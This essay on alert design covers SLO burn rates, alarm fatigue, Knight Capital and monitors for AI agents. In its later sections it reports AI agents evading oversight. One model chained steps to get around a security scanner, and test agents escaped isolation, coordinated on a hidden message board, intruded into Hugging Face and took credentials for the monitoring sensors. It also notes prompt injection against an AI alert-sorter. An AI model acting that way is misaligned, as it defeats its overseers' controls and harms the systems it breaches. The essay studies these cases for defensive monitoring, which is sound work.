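The cumulative-sum test detects a change in the error rate. Engineers who run large online services often check instead whether the current rate is low enough to meet a target. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its Site Reliability Workbook, bases alerts on a service level objective (SLO), such as handling 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error allowance, so a bank that processes a million payments a month could get 1,000 of them wrong and still meet this target.

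The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the rate that would use up the allowance exactly at the end of the 30 days. At a burn rate of 1, the allowance lasts the whole month. At a burn rate of 10, it lasts three days. The share used during any window is the burn rate multiplied by the window's length and divided by 30 days. Google recommends these starting points:

| Window | Burn rate | Error rate | Allowance used | Response |
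|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 2% | Page |
| 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 5% | Page |
| 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | Ticket |

A ticket is a task for the next working day. The one-hour window responds quickly to severe faults. If every payment fails, the hourly average failure rate passes 1.44% in about 52 seconds, and if 5% fail, it takes 17 minutes. The three-day window catches small, persistent faults that would never justify waking anyone.

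Simpler rules do worse. A rule that alerts whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. A rule that alerts only after a problem has lasted continuously for ten minutes would never detect a service that failed completely for five minutes in every ten.

A long window also keeps an alert active after the fault has ended, because the bad minutes stay in the average. Google adds a second window, one-twelfth as long, and requires both averages to exceed the threshold. For example, the one-hour alert also checks the last five minutes, so it stops about five minutes after the errors do, instead of an hour later. An analyst who receives the page can assume the fault is probably still going on.

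The method fails at low volume because a single error sharply raises the error rate. If a service gets 10 requests an hour and one fails, the hourly error rate is 10%, or 100 times the sustainable rate. (Google's chapter gives 1,000 times, apparently by mistake.) That failure uses 13.9% of the month's allowance and triggers a page.

The bank's locks have the same problem. At 15 locks an hour, a single wrong one would trigger a page under a 99.9% target, and the agent normally makes three or four wrong locks a day. A 98% target would be more realistic, but a rise in wrong locks from 1% to 3% would then be too small to page anyone. The three-day average would take about 36 hours to reach 2% and open a ticket. A cumulative-sum test with a limit of 300 would detect the rise in 28 hours, with about as few false alarms. It is faster partly because the bank has set it to look for a rise of that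 size. The allowance method doesn't require the bank to guess the size of the rise, and it directly measures how much harm the bank has agreed to accept.

Google suggests combining small services that share a cause of failure, lowering the target, or generating artificial requests. The bank could create test accounts and simulate ordinary logins by their owners, so that any lock on those accounts would be an error. But the app update might affect real phones and not simulated ones. The successful tests would then hide the real errors in the average, so the bank should report real and simulated logins separately.

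### Long-running agents

Counting errors doesn't detect a failure in which no single step is an error. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model kept trying when a restriction blocked it, whereas earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. In one case it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together worked around a security scanner, and it wrote openly in its reasoning that this was the purpose.

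OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, or trajectory, for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI then reran a small set of the earlier situations with this monitor and other new safeguards. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones.

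The company gives no detection or false alarm rate, and it judged the severity itself. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out. The account is good evidence that such failures happen in real use, but weak evidence of how reliably the monitor finds them.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) introduces about 6,200 records of agents at work, including some in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. A language model flagged 78% of these harmful runs when it judged each of the agent's actions separately, and 94% when it could also read everything that had come before. Both figures allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless runs.

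The alerts often came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of the split-up attacks. Most of the other flags came too early, on preparatory steps. An early flag might still prevent the harm, but a reviewer checking the run at that point would find little wrong and might let it continue.

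Other researchers have looked for agents that fail by accident:

- Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network to learn which plans suit which tasks and what order the steps usually come in.
- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model to judge a run and name the first faulty step. Their dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them altered to contain a fault.
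- Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used software that predicts each step from healthy runs and adds up the surprises with Page's rule. He also tried fixed checks, such as recalculating a total from the figures the agent had received.

| Monitor | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, with full history | 94% | up to 10% |
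| Advani, on invented faults | 91% | about 5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 82% | about 17% |
| Dubey, running score | 54% | 17% |
| Dubey, fixed checks | 60% | 0 of 63 |

The false alarm rates for Advani and for Liu and colleagues are calculated from the precision and recall they report. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors, except for Dubey's two methods, which he tested on the same runs.

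Most of these false alarm rates would be too high in practice. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught 94% of the harmful runs and flagged 10% of the others, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts would be correct. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an even higher rate for formal rule-based monitors, which caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Dubey's fixed checks look much better, but he wrote them after inspecting failures in the runs he tested them on. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures and again raised no false alarms, on 64 good runs. That makes 127 good runs in total without a false alarm, which by the rule of three is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 2.4%. Adding a check that the agent had made every required request raised the catch rate on the later runs to 93%. These checks are a very good choice where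 the bank can state in advance what a finished task must contain, but they can't help where nobody knows the right sequence of actions.

Long runs are harder to judge, although a sequence monitor should be most useful on them. Advani's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. *TRACE* (2026) found that its misses were mostly cases where the danger came from how steps connected, while its false alarms came mostly from security-related words such as "disarm".

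The record of a run often contains the evidence a monitor needs. Wang and colleagues used a language model to examine 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction.

Detecting that a run has gone wrong is also easier than finding where it went wrong. The model that Liu and colleagues trained correctly identified and described the first faulty step in 54% of cases, while general-purpose models did so in less than 10%. A bank that wants to restore the state from just before the error would therefore often need a person to find that step.

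### One fault, many alerts

The agent wrongly locked 300 accounts after the app update made it misread customers' phones. A detector that scored every lock separately could have sent 300 alerts. Analysts need a single alert showing that 300 locks in 50 minutes all involved the new version of the app, because the shared version number points to the update as the cause.

Software groups alerts that are close in time and share a feature, such as the app version, the agent's version or the rule that triggered the lock. Google's allowance alerts need grouping too, because a fault that uses 10% of the allowance in five minutes meets the conditions for the one-hour, six-hour and three-day alerts. The system should suppress the two less urgent ones.

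Grouping can also hide a second problem. If thieves attack the bank on the afternoon of the faulty update, the accounts involved may be added to a group that analysts have already dismissed as a software bug. The bank can reduce this risk by reopening a group when accounts without the shared feature are added to it. Google warns of a similar danger when small services are combined for monitoring, because one can fail completely without changing the combined error rate much.

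Some faults spread too fast for any alert. A service with a 99.999% target uses up its monthly error allowance after 26 seconds of complete failure, before most monitoring systems could notify anyone. Google addresses this with staged releases. If a change goes to 1% of users first and fails for all of them, the allowance lasts 43 minutes. A staged release would also have limited the CrowdStrike failure.

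### Watching many measures at once

The bank might also track complaints, refused payments, repeat lockouts and other signs of trouble, but each new measure adds false alarms. Suppose the bank keeps 20 independent cumulative-sum scores on the same locks, each with a limit of 200. Each score raises a false alarm about once in 8,500 locks, so together they raise one about every 425 locks, or roughly once a day. To get back to one every 24 days, the bank would have to raise each limit to about 345, and it would then take 32 hours instead of 18 to detect a rise from 1% to 3%.

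The same arithmetic applies to checking one thing repeatedly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) considers a detector that looks for false statements after every token (a word or part of a word). The detector has about 120 chances to raise a false alarm in a 120-token text, so keeping false alarms to 1% of texts requires a false-alarm rate near one in 10,000 per token.

In practice, measures tend to rise and fall together, so the true number of false alarms is usually lower than this calculation gives. Dubey's monitor scores the agent's text, actions and uncertainty separately and takes the highest score. He records the peak of that score in each healthy run, then sets a single limit that only a chosen share of healthy runs would exceed. This accounts for both the number of measures and how often they are checked, so he doesn't have to guess the false alarm rate.

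A measure that goes off only after the damage is visible adds false alarms without giving people more time to respond. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a signal as an early warning only if its alarm comes before the alarm on accuracy, its false alarms stay within the set rate, and both hold across several models. The bank could drop any measure that never goes off before customers start to complain.

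### When normal behaviour changes

All these methods compare current behaviour with a baseline, which can go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible causes in systems built on language models, including changes in what users ask, in the model, in the tools it calls and in the rules on what it should refuse. Classic change detectors often require the normal pattern to be known in advance or to have a simple mathematical form. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes this as impractical for the varied inputs and outputs of generative AI and proposes a method that learns from past observations how the data may have shifted.

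If the share of wrong locks rose modestly to a steady 1.5% and the bank accepted that, a score limit of 200 would trigger an alert about every 1,700 locks, five times as often as before. Changing the agent's model can have a larger effect. When Dubey calibrated his monitor on one language model and applied it to another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its accuracy. After changing the model, the bank should therefore require approval for more actions until it has collected enough healthy runs to recalibrate.

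A detector that updates its baseline automatically can miss a slow rise in errors. If it compares each week with the week before, the error rate can rise by a tenth of a percentage point every week for a year without an alarm. Dubey likewise found that every monitor he tested that looked for surprising steps missed slow drift away from the agent's goal. A sensible compromise is to let the baseline follow harmless patterns, such as busier Mondays, but keep a fixed error limit that only a person can change.

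### A monitor that has gone silent

A detector sends no alerts when it has crashed or when it has found nothing to report. To show that it is still running, it can send a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, such as every minute. A separate program alerts someone if several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive. That program should run on different equipment, because a power cut that stops both would also stop the warning.

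A heartbeat shows that the detector is running, but not that it is still receiving data. If the log of locks stops arriving, the detector counts zero errors in zero locks and finds nothing wrong. Documentation from Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, recommends a separate alert for when expected traffic disappears, because a success rate can't reveal the loss. At a steady 15 locks an hour, an hour with none would occur by chance about once in three million hours, so the bank could safely page someone after one such hour. It would need to wait longer at times of day when locks are rarer.

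The most complete test is to plant a known mistake, because this checks the log, the detector and the notification together. Once an hour, the bank could have the agent wrongly lock a test account, then check that an alert reaches the analyst's queue. If no alert arrives, the bank should slow the agent down or require approval until someone has repaired the monitor, because it let the agent act first on the assumption that monitoring would avert 70% of the harm.

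## Whether people respond to the alerts they get

A test alert can reach the analyst's queue and go unread. The bank's estimate that monitoring prevents 70% of the harm from a wrong lock assumes that analysts act on the alerts they get. If they acted on only half of the true alerts, monitoring would prevent only about 35% of the harm. Approving each lock beforehand would then be worth $3.90 instead of $1.80, far less than the $28.50 cost of delay. The bank would still let the agent act first, but its customers would bear more than twice as much harm from wrong locks.

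Alert fatigue, which hospitals call alarm fatigue, happens when people get so many alerts, most of them false or unimportant, that they pay less attention and respond less. People who approve requests all day also get fatigued, but a request they ignore only delays an action, whereas an ignored alert lets harm continue.

### An alarm every eight minutes at each bed

Monitors in intensive care track each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 intensive-care beds of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

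Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems with the other signals recorded at the same moment. An alarm for a stopped heart was false, for example, if blood pressure stayed normal. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% ended too soon to warrant treatment.

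The causes were mostly mundane. Monitors misread weak signals from some of the wires attached to the patient even when other wires carried a clear one, and a patient brushing their teeth could trigger an alarm that sounded until somebody silenced it. The hospital had also turned on the sound for five kinds of heart-rhythm message that the manufacturer had left silent. One was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can last for days, and Drew and colleagues list persistent atrial fibrillation among the causes of excessive alarms.

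In *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014) recorded 426 alarms during 40 hours in a coronary unit, including 199 from pumps, ventilators and other equipment that Drew and colleagues did not count. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), a review of earlier research, reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working hours responding to alarms.

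The evidence that frequent alarms make nurses respond less is weaker than the evidence that alarms are frequent. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) points out that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and do not agree on how to measure it. A hospital that halves its alarms therefore can't assume that its nurses will miss half as many.

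Hospitals can reduce the alarms. Whalen and colleagues (2014) cut weekly audible alarms on a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center by 89%, mainly by changing the monitors' default settings, which apply to every patient. They compared the ward only with its own past. Bonafide and colleagues (2018) ran a stricter test at a children's hospital, where they randomly assigned some units to hold short meetings about the patients with the most alarms. Patients whom staff discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day afterwards than patients they didn't discuss. But each meeting could help only a few patients, and across whole units the meetings reduced alarms by only about two per patient per day, a result compatible with no effect.

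### Alarm rates in industrial plants

Industrial engineers have set limits on how many alarms one person should receive. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that run industrial plants, allows an operator an average of one alarm every ten minutes during normal operation and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, classes about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. In Drew and colleagues' study, a single bed produced more than 150 alarms a day.

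An accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 strongly influenced these limits. A morning thunderstorm disturbed the plant, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. About five hours after the storm, escaping hydrocarbons exploded. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. Two operators were supposed to recognise, acknowledge and act on an alarm every 2.4 seconds, about 25 times the rate that EEMUA allows after an upset.

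A better alarm system alone might not have prevented the explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also blames poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the decision to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. It adds that the control screens gave no overview of the process. If operators had been able to compare what entered the vessel with what left it, they might have found the shut valve without reading any alarms.

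The hospital's problem was mostly false alarms, but many of the refinery's alarms were probably accurate and resulted from the same disturbance. Making each alarm more accurate would not have reduced those much. The refinery needed to group or suppress related alarms, as the bank would after a faulty app update.

Keeping alerts within a rate limit doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to them, either. The bank's detector sends 585 alerts a month, or about 20 a day, which is well within both industrial limits, but five in six are false. An analyst could have plenty of time to read them and still have stopped expecting to find a real problem.

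### Acting on an alert and relying on silence

People who receive many false alerts respond more slowly to the next one or ignore it, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. This is a drop in compliance, which psychologists distinguish from reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert comes, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while none comes. At the bank, an analyst complies by investigating an alert and relies on the detector by doing other work when the queue is empty.

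In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no warning aid. The other groups each had a different kind of aid and knew which errors to expect.

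| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | True alerts that students acted on | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 96% | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 93% | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 100% | 2.61 |

The detection score measures how well students distinguished failures from normal readings. Students whose aid gave false alarms scored lower than those with no aid. They acted on nearly all the true alerts, but also on 35% of the false ones. While the aid was silent, they did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect aid. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had no need to watch the gauge during those periods, but the false alarms seem to have made them distrust its silence anyway.

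For the bank, this would mean that false alarms do more than waste investigation time. Analysts who distrust the detector may start checking unflagged locks instead of working through the queue. However, Dixon and colleagues had only eight students in each group, and other experiments differ on which error does more damage. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people followed alerts without checking them about 25% less often when 70% of alerts were correct instead of 90%. Their trust in silence fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped by only five percentage points, from 98% to 93%.

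### Controllers who did not cry wolf

Air traffic control software warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. In a study outside the laboratory, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 of these warnings and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

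Those controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they could judge a warning quickly. The bank's analysts learn of a lock only from the alert, so they are more like a nurse who hears an alarm from another room. The lack of a cry-wolf effect among controllers is therefore good evidence that false alarms do little damage when people can see for themselves what is happening, but it is weak evidence about anomaly alerting.

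Higher estimates of useless warnings need careful interpretation. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of these conflict warnings and 91% of low-altitude warnings in the same kind of airspace were a nuisance. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers ignored any warnings that mattered. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts who reviewed each event at a West African control centre judged 313 of its 315 conflict warnings over 11 months to be false. Controllers weren't overwhelmed, because they got only about one warning a day, but with just two genuine warnings in that time, they had little reason to expect the next one to be real.

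### How reliable an aid has to be

Designers often quote a rule that a warning aid must be right about 70% of the time to be worth having. It comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who found that people did better with an aid than without one if it was more than roughly 70% reliable, and worse if it was less reliable than that.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA, using stricter methods and 12 studies. They estimated the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%, so an aid that is wrong more often than right might still help. They found no reliable link between precision and how much an aid helped.

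Reliability in this rule means the share of all judgements that are correct, including correct silences. When failures are rare, correct silences make up most of that share. The bank's detector judges 9,495 of 10,000 locks correctly, which makes it 95% reliable, although only 15% of its alerts are real. A detector that never sent an alert would score 99%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts aircraft conflicts. The software passed the test comfortably when they counted a large set of easy correct silences and failed when they counted none. The 70% rule may suit a laboratory task in which half the trials contain a failure, but the bank shouldn't use it to judge an anomaly detector.

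People may also respond to an unreliable aid by checking it against other evidence, rather than obeying or ignoring it. Schuler combined 22 studies in which participants did two tasks at once, and distinguished blindly following alerts from checking them. Participants switched from mostly following alerts to mostly checking them when the share of correct alerts fell below about 70%. They switched from mostly relying on silence to mostly checking when the share of correct silences fell below about 60%. Only a handful of the studies measured checking, so both figures are rough. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) add in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that some people keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

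Schuler also sets out a rule, proposed by the researcher Jessie Yang, for when checking is best. A person should check an alert if both of these are true:

- precision > cost of a check ÷ what acting on a real problem saves
- precision < 1 − cost of a check ÷ what acting on a false alarm would lose

The first condition is the alert threshold from the cost rule, which was $5 ÷ $160, or 3.1%, for a wrong lock reached after 20 minutes. The second is the precision an alert would need for an analyst to unlock the account without checking. Unlocking an account that a thief controls costs $1,500, so precision would have to exceed 99.7%. Analysts should therefore check alerts that are right 15% of the time, and ignoring them is a costly mistake. If precision fell to 2%, ignoring them would be sensible. A low response rate can thus be a sign of fatigue or of a badly set threshold, and retraining the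 analysts would fix only the fatigue.

### Security and software teams

Security alerts have far lower precision than the alerts nurses get. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Limin Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one security operations centre collected over four years. About 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. Many of the others recorded failed attacks, or unusual activity with an innocent explanation, such as an administrator testing the network. Investigating every alert for five minutes would have taken about 820 analysts working eight-hour days.

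No team could do that, so people don't investigate most alerts. Vectra, which sells detection software, surveyed 2,000 analysts in 2023 and reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. Those figures are the analysts' own estimates, and Vectra profits from the problem. The share ignored is also a poor measure of danger, because a team could ignore two-thirds of its alerts without harm or miss an important one by ignoring only 1%. The bank should instead sample the alerts that nobody opened and count the real problems among them.

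Software teams tend to limit how many interruptions people get. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), written by Google engineers, recommends at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because finding the cause of an incident, fixing it and writing up what happened takes about six hours. Under this limit, 300 alerts about one faulty app update count as one incident. A team that regularly exceeds the limit is putting off repairs, which leads to more alerts later.

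### Letting a language model sort the alerts

Language models can now read alerts before people do and discard those that look harmless. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used one to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security records, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In July 2026 the system connected several signals and flagged an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents, which OpenAI later concluded were probably its own. Other models then reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

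Hugging Face did not publish how many real signals the system dismisses, and one detected intrusion is not enough to estimate it. As a rough substitute, the table applies rates from the reasoning stage of auto mode to the bank's monthly alerts. That stage cleared about 95% of the fast filter's false alarms and 11% of its correct blocks.

| | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts that reach analysts | 90 | 80 |
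| False alarms that reach analysts | 495 | 25 |
| Precision | 15% | 76% |
| Wrong locks that nobody sees | 10 | 20 |

Sorting spares analysts about 480 alerts, worth $2,400 of their time, and loses about $1,600 by dismissing ten true ones. This saves money if analysts would otherwise have opened every alert, and much more if they were already ignoring some, because they would probably respond to more of the remaining alerts. Sorting loses money when mistakes are as expensive as a wrong deletion, where an analyst saves $10,000 by opening a true alert, because dismissing even one of those would cancel several months of savings.

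A sorting model's errors can also go unnoticed, because nobody ordinarily reads the alerts it dismisses. Checking a random 100 of the 480 dismissed alerts would cost the bank $500 a month and turn up about two real problems. Those two would be worth studying closely, because an intruder who learned what the model treats as harmless could disguise an attack to match. An intruder might also plant instructions in the records for the model to dismiss the alert, so the bank should use fixed rules to send the most serious alerts straight to a person.

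### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Removing alerts has the best support. Boston's 89% reduction shows how many can be removed. Drew and colleagues suggest starting by announcing atrial fibrillation only when it starts or stops, and by letting staff set a short delay before an alarm for a reading that may correct itself. A good test for keeping an alert is whether anyone can say what the recipient would do if it were true. This is better than deleting any alert that nobody has acted on for a year, as teams sometimes do, because that would also remove warnings of rare disasters.

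HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states as a principle that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. The lessons that IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, draws from Milford Haven include a documented response for each alarm and a limit on the total number of alarms. The bank's alert about the app update could read: "Locks on the new app version are far above normal. Phone two of these customers. If both pass the identity check, suspend the agent." This might have saved the analyst much of the 18 minutes spent deciding what to do. The advice comes from accident investigations rather than trials, so nobody knows how much time it saves on average.

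Severity levels help only if few alerts reach the top one. ISA-18.2 suggests that about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority and about 80% the lowest. Levels can creep upwards, as they did at the San Francisco hospital, where each decision to make a silent message audible may have looked worthwhile on its own. A bank could try to prevent this by requiring anyone who raises the level of one kind of alert to lower the level of another.

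Naming one person to answer each alert is common advice, but there is little direct evidence that it works. It is meant to prevent failures like the 2010 hospital death, in which the alarms sounded for everyone on the unit. Hugging Face made a related change after the intrusion into its systems, and a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Telling analysts how often an alert is right is easy and seems to help a little. Schuler found that people who knew the rates adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn them from experience. The wording also matters. In a study he cites, 48 doctors correctly interpreted a positive test in 10% of cases when given probabilities, and in 46% when given the same facts as counts of people. A count such as "Of the last 100 alerts like this, 15 were real" is therefore better than a percentage.

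### Planted alerts

To counter the boredom of looking for something that almost never appears, airport security software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray pictures of real passengers' bags and tells screeners at once whether they caught the planted item. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in the laboratory why this might be needed. Volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one. When only one in a hundred did, they became quicker to decide that nothing was there and missed 30%.

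If the bank plants 60 known wrong locks on test accounts among its 585 monthly alerts, analysts can expect 23% of alerts to need action, up from 15%. The extra alerts cost $300 in analysts' time. They also let the bank measure directly how often people respond, a measurement that Drew and colleagues and most security teams lack. If analysts acted correctly on 54 of the 60, their true response rate would probably lie between about 80% and 95%.

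Planted alerts can also give misleading results, because analysts may learn to recognise the test accounts. Frequent tests could make analysts assume that a real alert is another exercise, so the bank should require them to treat every alert as genuine until the system reveals whether it was a test. It should send some tests at night and at weekends, since an analyst who responds reliably during the day may not answer a page at 3 a.m.

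## Whether an alert stops the system in time

After an analyst acknowledges an alert, the agent keeps acting until someone stops it. Stopping it in time requires a working control, the authority to use it and a quick decision. When the app update made the bank's agent misread customers' phones, the agent locked 108 of the 300 accounts after the analyst had acknowledged the alert.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

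Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges cost it more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

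In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer detected when it had filled an order. When customers' orders reached that server, it kept buying and selling without limit. The program made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

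The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error in the program. It had sent 97 of these emails by 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC found that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the losses. This is easier to see in hindsight, but staff had about twice as long to find the fault as the program then took to cause the losses.

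Soon after the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order, but the program kept trading. Exceeding the account's $2 million limit did not block further orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the program was still running, and one attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old code on those servers too, which led to more uncontrolled orders.

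By the time the program was stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in others. Knight still held these positions after the orders stopped, and it took its loss on them. If the loss built up evenly, it grew by about $10 million a minute. At that rate, an engineer who disconnected the program after five minutes, without understanding the fault, would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

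An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. At the average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. A stop at that level might have triggered unnecessarily on ordinary days, because the account also held trades from other sources, but even a limit of $100 million would have ended the episode within a minute. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. In 2011, it had also lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it responded with changes aimed mainly at that error.

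### Trading rules for before and after an order

The US market access rule, which already applied to Knight, requires brokers to block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed preset capital limits or appear erroneous or duplicated. It also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

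The EU's rules are more specific about time. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied to firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018, covers three stages:

- Before an order goes out, the firm must check its price, value and volume. If a strategy repeats itself more than a preset number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
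- While the algorithm is trading, staff must monitor it in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event.
- After trades take place, the firm must keep checking its exposure and act when a check fails, if necessary by shutting the algorithm down.

The firm must also have a kill function that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The kill function can't reverse trades that have already gone through.

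At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second delay in the alert would have cost less than $1 million. If somebody had then taken five minutes to decide what to do, Knight would have lost another $50 million. The limit on repeated trades would probably have helped Knight most, because it works without waiting for a person.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began with agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a history of the warnings. Times are in UTC.

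- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- 27 June: a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- 5 July: a second alert followed after the agents' activity had made an internal service crash. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
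- 11 July, 16:07: an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours, agents went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together.
- 19 July, 12:03: a third alert reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, which Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

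The first alert came two weeks before the intrusion, and the responders correctly identified which test had caused it. Detection and much of the diagnosis worked, but they did not prevent the intrusion because the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen the message board a month before that alert. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how important it was.

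Stopping the test on 27 June might only have postponed the intrusion. OpenAI interrupted the tests on 5 July, but the agents regained internet access within a day of the restart. A pause prevents harm if people use it to find out what the system has been doing. The responders in July fixed the weaknesses they knew about but did not learn that the agents were working together.

In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and gained control of a research cluster.

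Most of this history relies on OpenAI's own account. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not the earlier decisions about alerts.

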